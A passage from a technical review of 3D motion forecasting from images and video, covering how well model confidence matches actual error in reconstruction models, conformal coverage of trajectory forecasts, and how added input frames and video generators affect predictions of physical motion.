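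The method can predict only motion that the physics engine simulates. It has no model of what a person or a dog will decide to do, and it simulates a drawer's runners only if somebody adds them. Everyday footage contains many such cases, which the learned forecasters have a chance of picking up from video.

### Samples, variances and single answers

The models differ in how they express uncertainty, and the table lists this along with what each needs to know beforehand.

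| Model | Input | Forecast | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoMap | One image, estimated depth, object outlines, optional text | Path of every visible point, about 50 steps | Samples |
| MolmoMotion | One or three frames, 3D start points, description of the action | Selected points, up to about two seconds | Samples |
| ObjectForesight | Three frames with the object's poses | Eight poses of one rigid object | Samples |
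| MotionForesight | Seven frames with estimated depth | One object's points, 15 frames | Single answer |
| TrackCast | Four frames of reconstructed tracks | One object's whole surface, 2.4 seconds | Samples |
| FR3D | Four frames | Scene geometry and camera path, two seconds or more | Single answer |
| PointWorld | One or a few depth images, planned robot motion | All scene points, one second | Single answer with a variance per point |
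| PhysGen3D | One image, velocities chosen by the user | Simulated motion | One run per setting |

The four models that draw samples could supply probabilities, but they are mainly scored by distance to one recorded future, often using the best of five or ten samples. These scores, like Myriad's on real video, do not test probabilities. One could get a distribution from PhysGen3D by running it many times with varied velocities and friction, as Battaglia and colleagues did with block towers. The spread of those inputs would determine the forecast's confidence and would have to be learned from data.

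### Whether 3D output is more accurate than 2D output

A fair test would train two versions of one network on the same clips, one to output 3D paths and the other to output image paths. It would then lift the image paths into space with equally good depth estimates. No comparison so far fully meets this standard. Track2Act made large errors on PointMotionBench even with true depth, but these may come from its training data or design. Qi and colleagues' 2019 driving experiment is closer to a controlled test, and 3D output did better there only when the network handled the camera's motion separately.

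The most careful recent experiment on a related question, *Learning the 4D World through Point Trajectory Forecasting* (2026), trained a multi-camera video model on video alone and on video plus 3D point tracks, with the same training budget. Adding the tracks raised the share of points tracked in the generated videos that were close to their true 3D positions from 51% to 65% on real robot recordings and from 27% to 34% on everyday scenes with people. In real pick-and-place trials with a version that also outputs robot commands, average success rose from 56% to 68% over three tasks with 24 trials each. That difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, although results on simulated tasks also improved.

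Learning to forecast 3D tracks improved the model's video. But both versions output pixels, and the comparison includes no version trained only on 2D image tracks, so the gain could come from learning to track points in general rather than from the third coordinate.

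## Audits of whether stated confidence matches actual error

The usual scores for 3D forecasters do not test their probabilities. Researchers have checked stated confidence far more thoroughly in models that reconstruct the 3D geometry of scenes a camera has already filmed. Such a model takes one or more images and outputs a pointmap with a confidence value for every pixel. Forecasters often build on these models. FR3D, for example, learned to forecast driving scenes by imitating the reconstruction model CUT3R.

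### What a confidence value means

Most of these models learn confidence in the same way as DUSt3R, an early and influential one. For a pixel whose predicted 3D point lies at a distance e from the true point, the training loss is

C · e − α log C,

where C is the confidence and α is a positive constant that the developers choose. The first term makes errors more expensive where confidence is high. The second rewards high confidence, so the network gains nothing by setting C low everywhere. The derivative with respect to C is e − α/C, which is zero at C = α/e. The second derivative, α/C², is positive, so this point is a minimum.

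The network must output the confidence C without access to the error e, so it gives similar confidence to pixels that look similar, even though their errors differ. Because the loss is linear in e, the best C for such a group depends only on the group's mean error and equals α divided by that mean. A confidence of C therefore implies a mean error of α/C.

With α = 0.2 and C = 10, the implied error is 0.02. This is a fraction of the mean distance of the points from the origin, because training divides each pointmap by that distance. If the mean distance is 3 m, an error of 0.02 corresponds to 6 cm. A true error 2.4 times larger would be 0.048, or about 14 cm.

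The loss also implies how errors should spread around their mean. Read as a likelihood, it corresponds to the exponential distribution

p(e) = (C/α) exp(−C e/α).

Under this distribution, 90% of errors are smaller than ln 10 ≈ 2.3 times the implied error, so a point with an implied error of 6 cm has a 90% region with a radius of about 14 cm.

Many reconstruction programs discard all points below a fixed confidence, which works as intended only if the same confidence value corresponds to the same error in every scene. *Trust It or Not* (2026) proposes a predictive distribution to replace DUSt3R's confidence and warns that the original value was never meant as a variance.

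### Seven models on 13 datasets

Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, compared the errors implied by seven released models' stated confidence with their actual errors. They ran the models on eight-frame clips from 13 datasets, covering indoor scans, driving, and computer-generated films. The audit included 168 combinations of model, dataset and output head (most models have two heads), and about 28 billion pixels.

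Within a single image, predictions with lower confidence tend to have larger errors. The median rank correlation between implied and actual error was 0.43, and it exceeded 0.10 in 166 of the 168 settings. In half of the settings, however, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of the images.

The errors implied by the models' stated confidence are too small, by a factor of 2.4 in the median setting. To see how this factor varies with confidence, Deng and colleagues sorted pixels into 14 bins by confidence and divided the actual error in each bin by the implied error. They estimated the uncertainty of each ratio by resampling whole scenes, because pixels from the same scene share a camera and are not independent. In the five models trained on true geometry, 1,224 bins clearly missed the target, and all were overconfident.

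| Model | Rank correlation within images | Actual ÷ implied error, least to most confident pixels | Slope | Share covered by 90% regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.49 | 1.3 to 3.2 | 0.70 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 0.47 | 1.7 to 3.2 | 0.76 | 50% |
| MASt3R | 0.39 | 2.1 to 15.2 | 0.30 | 29% |
| CUT3R | 0.45 | 2.0 to 7.6 | 0.50 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 0.31 | 2.3 to 6.1 | 0.40 | 40% |
| StreamVGGT, against its teacher model | 0.43 | 1.3 to 1.0 | 1.01 | 90% |
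| VGGT | 0.21 | 0.7 to 3.7 | 0.42 | – |
| Perfect calibration | – | 1 to 1 | 1 | 90% |

The slope is the exponent b in the relation

actual error ≈ constant × (implied error)ᵇ.

With the median slope of 0.65, pixels whose implied error is ten times smaller have an actual error only about 4.5 times smaller. The models are therefore most overconfident about the pixels with the highest stated confidence, which are the ones a confidence threshold keeps.

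Errors 2.4 times larger than the stated confidence implies are enough to cause most of the shortfall in coverage. If the errors are exponentially distributed, a 90% region would then contain 1 − 0.1^(1/2.4), or 62%, of them. The five models' 90% regions contain 29% to 71% of the errors, and their 10% regions contain at most 3%.

VGGT has no coverage figure because its developers did not publish α, so the absolute size of its implied errors depends on a default value. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, an earlier test on a single dataset, also found VGGT's depth confidence too high, according to Deng and colleagues, but its measure ignored scale, so it could not show by how much.

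### Why more training does not help

Deng and colleagues tested whether DUSt3R was miscalibrated because its training had stopped too early. They trained it further, under its original loss, on CO3Dv2, one of the datasets it had learned from. The ratio of actual to implied error fell from 2.79 to 1.10 within about 300 updates and then stayed between 0.91 and 1.12. A new confidence head also became calibrated on its training frames, but it was overconfident on frames it had not seen. The network does reach the minimum of the loss, but only on the data it is currently training on.

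The formula C = α/e holds for an average over the training data, with errors that the developers measured against a particular target and in particular units. The researchers changed each of these conditions in turn while leaving the networks alone:

- StreamVGGT learned from another model's reconstructions. Against those, its confidence is nearly calibrated. Against true geometry, its errors are 2.2 times larger than implied.
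- MASt3R learned absolute scale on some datasets and only relative shape on others. On ScanNet's training scenes, its most confident pixels had errors 2.5 to 5.9 times the implied size when absolute scale counted, and 1.1 to 2.1 times when it did not.
- St4RTrack's ratio was 0.98 on the scenes it trained on and 6.05 on other scenes from the same datasets. For MonST3R the ratios were 1.38 and 2.34.

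Even with a generous allowance for noise, errors in the reference measurements account for at most 12.7% of the failing bins. DUSt3R is also just as overconfident on rendered scenes, where the geometry is exact.

Other designs are also miscalibrated. Marigold estimates depth by generating samples, and the disagreement among ten samples can serve as a measure of its uncertainty. The resulting 90% intervals contained only 17% to 41% of the true values. UniDepth v2 predicts its own error directly and overstates it by a factor of 3 to 34. The forecasting models MoMap, MolmoMotion and TrackCast also express uncertainty through samples, so they may be overconfident like Marigold, because samples can be closer to one another than to the truth.

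### A repair with two constants

Since the actual error follows a power of the implied error, one can correct the confidence without retraining the model. Writing σ for the implied error α/C, the corrected value is

σ′ = σ · exp(a + s · ln(σ/α)).

The constant a shifts all errors up or down, and s changes the slope. For DUSt3R, the median values across datasets are a = 0.19 and s = −0.22. With α = 0.2, these values double the implied error of a pixel with C = 10, from 0.02 to 0.04, and multiply that of a pixel with C = 100 by 3.3, from 0.002 to 0.0067. The ranking of the pixels stays the same.

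Deng and colleagues fitted the constants on half of each dataset's scenes and tested them on the other half. The median error factor fell from 2.4 to 1.11, and 90% regions covered 90.5% of the errors. With constants taken from the other twelve datasets, the factor was 1.35, compared with 1.46 for a correction that multiplies every implied error by the same number. MASt3R was still off by a factor of 2.2 after this correction.

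The repair fails for most individual scenes. Only about a third of the held-out scenes had coverage within five percentage points of the target, and the average was correct because scenes with too much coverage offset scenes with too little. Rescaling each scene with its own true geometry raised the share to about 87%, but having the true geometry would make the model unnecessary. Four published refinements, which give more weight to calibration frames with a similar spread of confidence values, did not help, because two scenes can have the same confidence values and very different errors.

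In *FoundationCov*, Li, Fei and colleagues (November 2026) froze three reconstruction models, including VGGT, and trained small networks to predict the variance of the errors from the models' internal features. The loss was the negative log-likelihood of the actual error under a normal distribution with the predicted variance, so it penalises variances that are too small or too large. The networks also predicted errors in camera position and rotation. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) observes that such models normally provide no uncertainty for either.

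On datasets absent from training, the predicted standard deviations were within a factor of about 1.6 of the observed errors, and coverage missed its target by nine percentage points on average. Using the predictions to weight measurements in two systems that track a moving camera reduced the error of the estimated path by 45% on average. The features of a frozen network thus contain more information about error size than its confidence value. However, the factor of 1.6 describes the range of medians over short image sequences, so it does not rule out the scene-by-scene failures that Deng and colleagues found.

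All of these results measure how far a model misplaces visible surfaces, such as the table and the cup in the photograph. A forecast inherits that error, but most of the uncertainty about the cup's fall comes from velocities and forces that the image does not show. The factor of 2.4 therefore does not carry over to forecasts, which might be better or worse calibrated.

### Video models that output their own confidence

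*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Princeton, introduces C3, a method that adds a confidence output to a video generator. The generator receives the first frame and a robot's planned actions, and predicts the rest of the video in a compressed code. A second network, the probe, takes the generator's internal features and outputs, for each small part of the code, the probability q that its error will be below a threshold ε. In the most flexible version, the user chooses ε.

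During training, the recorded video shows whether each part was in fact accurate (y = 1) or not (y = 0). One version of the probe learns by minimising the Brier score, (q − y)². If a part is accurate with probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

whose derivative, 2(q − p), is zero only at q = p. With p = 0.7, a probe that outputs 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and one that outputs 1 has 0.30. The Brier score is thus strictly proper, with lower values better. Training with cross-entropy, the log score with its sign reversed, gave nearly the same calibration.

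The researchers measured calibration by sorting the predictions into 20 bins by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of accurate parts. On 83 test recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot videos, the average gap was 0.073 and the largest was 0.174. They also recorded 50 runs on a real robot under conditions unlike the training data, with strange background objects, coloured lighting, clutter, unfamiliar targets, or a towel or toy attached to the gripper. In these runs, the average gap was 0.0998 and the largest was 0.171.

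That is a small loss of calibration for a large change of scene, but the test was limited to 50 runs of one robot arm. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee from proper scoring rules applies only to data like the training data. Calibration also depended on how the video was generated. With diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level, the average gap rose to 0.33 because the probe became far too cautious. Mei and colleagues suggest that the technique's recurrent procedure may be the cause, but leave a full analysis to later work.

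C3's confidence is close to calibrated but only weakly separates accurate parts of a video from inaccurate ones, the opposite of the reconstruction models. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.17 on Bridge, another robot dataset, and −0.15 on DROID, where a perfect ranking would give −1. Most parts of a generated video have small errors, since the table and walls do not move. If 95% of parts are accurate, a probe that outputs 95% everywhere is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify the other 5%. C3 does better than that, and its maps highlight objects that appear from nowhere in the gripper. But its errors are differences in compressed image codes, so they count a wrong colour like a wrong position and cannot be converted into centimetres.

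### Splitting a video model's uncertainty in two

Two months earlier, the same group had published S-QUBED, which needs no access to a model's internals. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, applied it to a generator that makes videos from text. A prompt such as "a cat doing something" is vague, so a language model first writes ten more specific versions of it. The video generator then makes ten videos for each version, 100 in all. S-QUBED converts prompts and videos into vectors and measures how widely they scatter, using entropy h, a measure of the spread of a distribution. Its formula is

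h(V | ℓ) = h(V | Z) + h(Z | ℓ),

where ℓ is the original prompt, Z the specific version and V the video. The second term measures the vagueness of the prompt, which the researchers call aleatoric. The first measures how much videos from the same specific prompt differ, which they call epistemic and attribute to gaps in the model's training.

The formula is incorrect as written. The right-hand side is the joint entropy of the video and the specific prompt, which equals the entropy of the video alone only if each video could have come from only one prompt. If the language model writes both "a cat asleep" and "a sleeping cat", the second term grows although the videos do not become more varied.

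The label "epistemic" is also doubtful. A detailed prompt for a coin toss should produce heads in half of the videos, and more training data would not change that. Conversely, a model can be consistently wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, a prompt for "Jeff Einstein" produced a video of Albert Einstein. If every sample showed Albert, the first term would be small and S-QUBED would report low epistemic uncertainty.

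The researchers correlated total uncertainty with how closely the generated videos matched the real clip that the prompt described, as measured by CLIP, a network that compares images by content. The correlation was negative, as it should be, and significant at the 99% level on the Panda-70M dataset but only at 89.9% on VidGen-1M. They had chosen CLIP over three other measures because it correlated best with human rankings of vagueness on ten prompts, which favours a positive result. A rank correlation tests only whether uncertain videos tend to be worse, although the researchers call the result calibration.

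### Myriad's spread and its error

The same limit applies to the straight line that Baumann and colleagues found between Myriad's stated spread and its final error on logarithmic axes, because the line stays straight if every stated value is multiplied by the same constant. If errors follow a normal distribution and a model states their standard deviation correctly, its 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes. Dividing every stated value by 2.4 leaves the plot's shape and correlation unchanged, but the intervals then cover only 51%. Such errors of scale occur in practice in reconstruction models, for which Deng and colleagues also fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes and found both the slope and the level wrong. Their procedure would work on Myriad without changes, with the tracker's positions as the reference, and would show whether its spread is the right size as well as whether it ranks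 predictions in the right order.

### Coverage of forecasts of future motion

A few studies have measured coverage for future motion, mostly of people and vehicles, and mostly after correcting the forecasts with *conformal prediction*. This method measures the errors of any fixed forecaster on cases held out from training. With 99 such errors, the 90th smallest is the radius of the 90% region around a new forecast. If the new case is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the radius at least 90% of the time. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors.

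*CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds regions meant to contain a person's future 3D poses with a chosen probability. It used existing forecasters, which took ten frames of recorded joint positions and predicted up to one second ahead. A pose sequence counted as covered only if the whole body stayed inside the region at every time step. With a 90% target, coverage on the Human3.6M dataset averaged 90.3% and ranged from 88.6% to 91.6% across 15 actions. An older method that corrects each time step separately covered 98%, with regions 3.6 times as large. In a test of collision warnings for factory robots, using the regions raised the share of collisions detected from 47% to 68% but lowered the share of warnings that were correct from 82% to 65%.

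These measurements of coverage for future 3D motion were made under favourable conditions. The input was a measured skeleton, so the forecaster did not have to interpret an image. On Human3.6M, the calibration and test recordings came from the same person. The regions are also the same size for every input at a given time step, so they do not reflect how hard each movement is to predict.

Average coverage can also hide failures on hard cases. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) examines forecasts of the position and orientation of a body-worn camera 10 to 30 frames ahead. Standard conformal prediction covered about 91% of cases overall. In the hardest quarter of cases, coverage ranged from 25% to 85% and missed the 90% target in all 108 combinations of participant, forecaster and time horizon. *SPARC* (2026), a method for motion forecasting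 around robots, states that its guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, not for each kind of case.

Most driving studies measure positions on the ground plane. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) compared three methods at a 95% target on the nuScenes dataset. An earlier method covered between 82% and 93% of positions, depending on how far ahead it predicted, and the conformal method covered 96% to 99%. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) likewise found that a network's own variances missed a 95% target and a conformal step brought coverage close to it.

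Such corrections depend on new cases resembling those used for calibration. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated a constant-velocity forecast on Boston traffic and tested it in Singapore. The change of city hardly affected the errors. Calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns did affect them, and only methods that allow for the shift recovered the target coverage.

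The closest test of a generative model's own probabilities for 3D object motion is in simulation. In *Back to the Future*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict where falling dominoes will come to rest, and checked how often the true final state fell inside the predicted regions. Regions meant to cover 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% of outcomes covered 34%, 79%, 88% and 91%. All four shares are multiples of 1/150, which suggests 150 test scenes. If so, chance could explain the shortfalls at 80% and 90%, but the shortfall at 50% is about four standard errors and the one at 95% is more than two. The network received the dominoes' exact starting positions and physical properties, so it avoided the largest uncertainties in predicting motion from a photograph.

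*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) comes closer to the full task because it calibrates the whole chain from a robot's observations to the future positions of objects. Its guarantee covers positions in a plane and again assumes that test scenes resemble calibration scenes.

No published study appears to have measured coverage for forecasts of 3D object motion from a single ordinary image. Such a study could use HOT3D, which supplies precise 3D positions for real objects that people handle, and MolmoMotion, which already draws samples on that dataset. MolmoMotion's published test used five samples per clip, which is too few to define a 90% region. The study would need perhaps a hundred per clip, along with several hundred independent recordings.

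## What earlier and later frames add

Most of the uncertainty in a forecast from a single photograph comes from not knowing the objects' velocities, which can be measured with a second frame. The improvement depends on how precisely the objects can be located in each frame and on the time between frames.

### A ball in free flight

Suppose a ball is flying through the air. Each frame gives its horizontal position with an error of 1 cm (all errors here are standard deviations). Its horizontal speed is unknown, but speeds in similar scenes have a spread of 2 m/s. Gravity's effect is known, so it adds no uncertainty. We want to forecast the ball's position half a second after the last frame.

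With a single frame, the unknown speed causes an error of 2 · 0.5 = 1 m, and the 1 cm hardly adds to it.

With two frames 1/30 s apart, at measured positions x₁ and x₂, the speed estimate is 30(x₂ − x₁), so the forecast is

x₂ + 0.5 · 30(x₂ − x₁) = 16x₂ − 15x₁.

The errors in the two positions are independent, so the forecast error is 1 cm · √(16² + 15²), or about 22 cm. The second frame removes almost four fifths of the error, but the extrapolation still multiplies the measurement error by about 22.

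With n frames, one can fit a straight line through the positions. The error of the forecast is then

σ √(1/n + (h + m)²/S),

where σ is the error in each frame, h is the time from the last frame to the forecast, m is the time from the middle of the frames to the last one, and S is the sum of the squared time differences between each frame and the middle. Seven frames at 30 per second have m = 0.1 s and S = 0.031 s², which gives an error of 3.4 cm.

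The time the frames span matters more than the number of frames. Using only the first and last of the seven frames, which are 0.2 s apart, gives an error of 4.3 cm. Seven frames from a high-speed camera at 240 frames per second span only 0.025 s and give an error of 23 cm, about the same as two consecutive frames from an ordinary camera.

### Forecasting and smoothing

Now suppose a frame taken 1 s after the last one is also available. The ball's horizontal position halfway in time between the two frames is the average of the two measured positions, with an error of 1 cm / √2, or 0.7 cm. This is about five times as accurate as the forecast from seven earlier frames, and it doesn't require an estimate of speed. The ball's height at that moment is the average of the two heights plus 1.2 m, because the path is curved.

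*Forecasting* estimates an object's motion at a given moment using only earlier frames, while *smoothing* uses frames from both before and after that moment. A forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches, but the frames on either side of a smoothed estimate limit its error.

Earlier and later frames also differ when someone may interfere with the object's motion. If a player could hit the ball during the half second, no number of earlier frames would show the hit, but the ball's position in a later frame would reflect it.

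### One frame and a larger network

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Frozen in a Frame* that no network, however large, can extract velocity from a single image without motion blur. Such an image depends only on the positions of things, so a network computes the same code for two scenes with the same positions and opposite velocities.

They tested the consequences on LeWM, a world model that predicts the feature vector of the next frame. On four benchmarks, a linear readout of the model's features recovered positions almost perfectly (R² of 0.94 to 0.98) but velocities no better than chance. They then trained their own models and started them from pixel-identical images with opposite velocities. Models that received a single frame always predicted the same future for both. A model that received three frames predicted futures 1.12 times as far apart as the simulator's for a pendulum,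 but only 0.21 times as far apart for a cart balancing a pole. Earlier frames therefore provide information about velocity, but a network may still use it poorly.

### Depth from a fall

Several frames can also reveal the scale that one image leaves open, because a falling object's acceleration in the image, f · g / Z, depends on its depth Z. If the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the measured acceleration is 1,962 pixels per second squared, then

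Z = 1,000 · 9.81 / 1,962 = 5 m.

Measuring acceleration takes at least three frames. For image positions y₁, y₂ and y₃ taken τ seconds apart, the estimate is (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃)/τ². A one-pixel error in each position gives an error of √6/τ² in the acceleration. With τ = 0.1 s, that is 245 pixels/s², which shifts the depth estimate by about 60 cm. With three consecutive frames at 30 per second, the error is about 2,200 pixels/s², larger than the acceleration itself. A model therefore needs a few tenths of a second of undisturbed fall to estimate scale from acceleration.

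The method does not work on generated video, because generated events have no reliable speed. In *Motion Without State* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues generated clips of rolling and bouncing balls with nine image-to-video models. Events took longer in longer clips. Apparent gravity was 5.6 to 7.3 times as strong in 3 s clips as in 8 s clips, so the formula would place the same ball nearer by that factor.

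### Measured effects of the number of input frames

Two systems presented in 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, forecast from a growing sequence of frames. One is the trajectory generator of Lu and colleagues, which uses the same network for tracking and forecasting. To track, the network uses image features from each available frame to place the points. To forecast later frames, it receives a learned placeholder instead of the features and continues the tracks from their past movement. During training, the researchers hid all frames after a randomly chosen one, so the network learned to switch from tracking to forecasting at any time.

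This design makes it easy to vary the number of input frames. The table shows the researchers' results alongside those from two other papers. Soraki and colleagues trained separate versions of ObjectForesight with different numbers of frames, and *HMPDM* (2026) describes a video generator for driving scenes. Lower is better in every row, but the units differ between rows.

| Forecast | 1 frame | 2 frames | 3–4 frames | 5–6 frames | 8–10 frames |
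|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, simulated shapes | 1,059 | 535 | 299 | – | 174 |
| Lu and colleagues, real objects (Physics101) | 18.99 | 15.82 | 14.04 | – | 11.42 |
| ObjectForesight, kitchen objects, cm | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *HMPDM*, driving video (FVD) | – | 117.4 | – | 104.9 | – |

On the simulated shapes, a second frame halves the error and eight frames cut it by 84%. In the ball example, a second frame reduced the squared error about twentyfold. The gain is probably smaller for the shapes because they collide, and even a small error in speed changes the outcome of a collision. Part of the measured gain may also come from a shorter forecast, if the clips end at the same frame regardless of how many frames the model receives.

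The gain on Physics101 is smaller, at 40% for eight frames. Its videos show objects sliding down ramps or hanging from springs, so much of what will happen can be predicted from the first frame. In a version for general videos, Lu and colleagues always supplied eight frames to steady the camera's motion and prevent forecasts in which nothing moves.

ObjectForesight improved with up to five frames of history and got worse with more. Soraki and colleagues suggest that longer histories add noise and that the model relies too heavily on the past path. Ten frames cover only about a sixth of a second in this dataset, so even the longest history was short. For three frames, their paper's table lists errors of 1.6 cm and 2.30°, which match the main experiment, but the text lists 1.8 cm and 7.03°. The table above uses the text's figures because they fit the neighbouring results better (7.61° for two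 frames and 7.69° for five).

Driving models also gain from longer histories. The system in *MASAR* (2026), which detects and forecasts road users, kept improving with up to eight frames, or four seconds, of history. *SHARP* (2026), a traffic forecaster, also predicted better with longer observation. On Physics-IQ, a benchmark of filmed experiments, video generators scored higher with several input frames than with one. Judging whether an event is physically possible also takes history, since the method in *PhysTrace* (2026) stayed near chance without it.

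### Forecasting pointmaps from a stream of frames

The second CVPR system, *Point4Cast* by Liu, Miraldo and colleagues, keeps a memory of 4,096 vectors and updates it with every new frame. Given one of the observed frames and any time t, past or future, it returns a pointmap, which holds the 3D position at time t of each surface point visible in that frame. Each pixel stands for the same point at every time, so subtracting the pointmaps for two times gives the scene flow between them.

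After each frame in training, the model had to output pointmaps for every moment of the clip, including later ones. The loss was the absolute difference from the true pointmaps, so the model learned to give a single answer. Liu and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work.

On PointOdyssey, a set of simulated scenes, Point4Cast predicted future points more accurately than reconstruction models extended either by having a video generator produce the next frames or by continuing the latest scene flow. Its error, measured as the distance from each predicted point to the nearest true one, was 0.481 for the next frame and 0.533 over the next ten, compared with 0.509 and 0.603 for the best alternatives.

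On the real videos of TAPVid-3D, which were absent from the training data, Point4Cast had an error of 0.810 for the next frame, compared with 0.881 for the best alternative. Over ten frames, its error of 1.259 was almost the same as the 1.271 of MonST3R, one of the reconstruction models, applied to generated frames. MonST3R did better on the reverse measure, from each true point to the nearest predicted one (1.326 against 1.456). Reconstructing frames that Point4Cast had received gave an error of 0.711, so forecasting one frame ahead added 14% to the error and forecasting ten frames added 77%.

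### A lamp in an earthquake

Forecasting from several frames takes two steps, which *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) calls state estimation and state transition. The model first infers the current positions and velocities from the frames, then predicts how they will change. An error in either step makes the forecast wrong, and a score for the whole video does not show which step failed.

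Li, Wang and colleagues separated the two steps in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026). They adapted six video generators to show how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The generators were Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5, Helios, Cosmos 3 Nano, Kandinsky World Model 1.0 and SANA-Video 2.0. Each receives a first image and the ceiling's movement, both as video and as numbers, and generates 12 seconds of video.

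The training set contained 5,206 simulated videos, based on 91 earthquake records and 15 buildings, with lamps in eight shapes and five lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 m. The researchers kept the original networks fixed and trained small added modules by flow matching, so the training objective included no law of motion. Before training, none of the generators produced a normal swing in 60 test cases. Afterwards, the lamp in Wan's videos was off by 18.7 mm on average in unseen cases, less than the width of one pixel.

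The simulated lamp obeys the equation

θ̈ + 2ζωθ̇ + ω² sin θ = −(ü/L) cos θ, with ω² = g/L,

where θ is the lamp's angle from the vertical, ü the horizontal acceleration of the ceiling, L the effective length of the pendulum and ζ = 0.005 the damping. The tests have three tiers, each of which requires a more exact version of the physics.

*Tier 1* concerns small swings, for which sin θ nearly equals θ. The lamp should swing widely when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's own frequency and hardly respond to much faster shaking. All six generators reproduced this resonance, with amplification errors of 0.1% to 6%.

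*Tier 2* concerns the rigid rod. A lamp at distance D from the pivot that moves sideways by x must rise by

z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/(2D).

The ceiling moves only horizontally, so the input doesn't specify how the lamp rises as it swings. Five generators kept the lamp on its circular path. In SANA's videos, the lamp's height was wrong in larger swings.

*Tier 3* concerns the period. Because sin θ is smaller than θ, the restoring force grows more slowly than the angle, so a wide swing takes longer than a narrow one. The period is roughly T₀(1 + θ₀²/16), where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ is the largest angle in radians. A 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° swing. The effect is almost absent from the training videos, where it accounts for 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

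To test the third tier, Li and colleagues released the lamp at different angles without any shaking. When the generators first received 2 s of a true swing that ended in the release position, five of the six reproduced the lengthening of the period, with a median between 60% and 132% of the correct amount. SANA reproduced it only at 45°.

A generator might copy the period from its history. To test this, the researchers replaced the true swing with an artificial one that ended in the same frame but had a period that did not depend on amplitude. If the generators had only been copying, the effect would have disappeared, but the share of the lengthening that they reproduced fell by only 2 to 20 percentage points, and this drop faded within six seconds.

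Only Wan reproduced the lengthening period from a single frame, and only in three of four random seeds. HunyuanVideo had the second-lowest overall error, but its lamp hung motionless in the air in all 40 releases from 60°, as did Helios' lamp. For each of the six generators, the lamp swung in at least 78 of 80 cases when released at 10° or 20°, close to where every training video starts.

A lamp pictured at 60° could be moving at any speed. The generators had to infer that it was starting from rest, in a position where no training video had started. Five of them produced the right motion when given earlier frames, so Li and colleagues conclude that a model that has learned the law may still generate a wrong video because it starts from a wrong state. The experiment supports this well for pendulums.

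### True, frozen and delayed histories

The generators produce the video in windows of two seconds, and each new window starts from the last two seconds of generated frames. The lamp's swing takes about a minute to die down, so most of its motion in any window carries over from the one before. The researchers altered this history in 24 unseen cases:

- *True history.* Replacing the generated frames with correct ones removed 61% to 76% of the horizontal error after the first two seconds. Most of the error therefore came from the state that each window inherited.
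- *Frozen history.* Repeating the last correct frame kept the lamp's position and appearance but removed its motion. The error became about ten times as large, so the generators do use the motion in the history.
- *Delayed history.* Shifting the correct frames by two, or 1/12 s, made five of the six generators less accurate than they were with their own generated frames. A lamp 1.1 m long goes through about 14° of its 360° cycle in that time, which misplaces it by up to a quarter of its amplitude.
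- *Redrawn history.* Rendering the generated swing again as clean images changed the error very little. The frames were sharp enough, but they showed the lamp in slightly the wrong phase of its swing.

Each window therefore adds roughly the same amount of error, so the average error grows almost in proportion to the number of windows. Starting new windows more often, by keeping fewer of each window's 48 new frames, also raised the damping in Wan's videos to as much as twice its normal value.

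### Unseen lengths and missed impacts

The training lamps were 0.81 to 1.51 m long, and the tests included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m. The researchers fitted the equation of motion to each generated swing to estimate the lamp's length. For Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios, the fitted length was outside the training range, on the correct side, in every case. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. If the models had imitated the closest training example, as Kang and colleagues had reported for other video models, the fitted lengths would have been close to those training lengths.

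The generators took the length from the image. Each also received the length as a number, but when that number was wrong, the swing still matched the lamp in the picture. Wan also transferred to a photograph of a real lamp, where its swings matched lengths of 1.44 to 1.63 m, compared with 1.41 to 1.57 m from the lamp's geometry.

Pretraining on general video seems to have mattered for this. Two smaller networks trained only on the lamp videos had about half Wan's error on 120 test cases, and with a 2 s history they also reproduced the lengthening period. But only 14 to 18 of their 36 fitted lengths extrapolated, compared with all 36 for Wan, and from a single frame at 45° or 60° they could not preserve the lamp's shape. The networks' low error on familiar cases was therefore a poor predictor of their performance on new ones.

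Brief events were harder to learn. The researchers trained another version of Wan on three systems together: the lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on the floor during an earthquake. When a rocking block hits the floor, its rotation slows abruptly. In the generated videos, the drop in speed was only 31% of the correct one, and it stayed below half even with a true history. The autoencoder that compresses the video preserved the drop almost perfectly, so the loss occurred in the generator. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because an impact lasts only a moment, while the lengthening of the period acts throughout every swing.

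The study provides little information about uncertainty, because the first image and the ceiling's movement almost completely determine the lamp's motion. The generators took only two sampling steps, which suits tasks with one correct answer. The experiment did not test whether a generator that has to guess the speed from a single frame would sample a range of speeds in the right proportions.

### Offline and streaming models

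Trackers and 3D reconstruction models are either *offline* or *streaming* (also called causal). An offline model receives the whole video, so its estimate for the tenth frame can use the twentieth, as in smoothing. A streaming model uses only the frames up to the current one, as a robot must.

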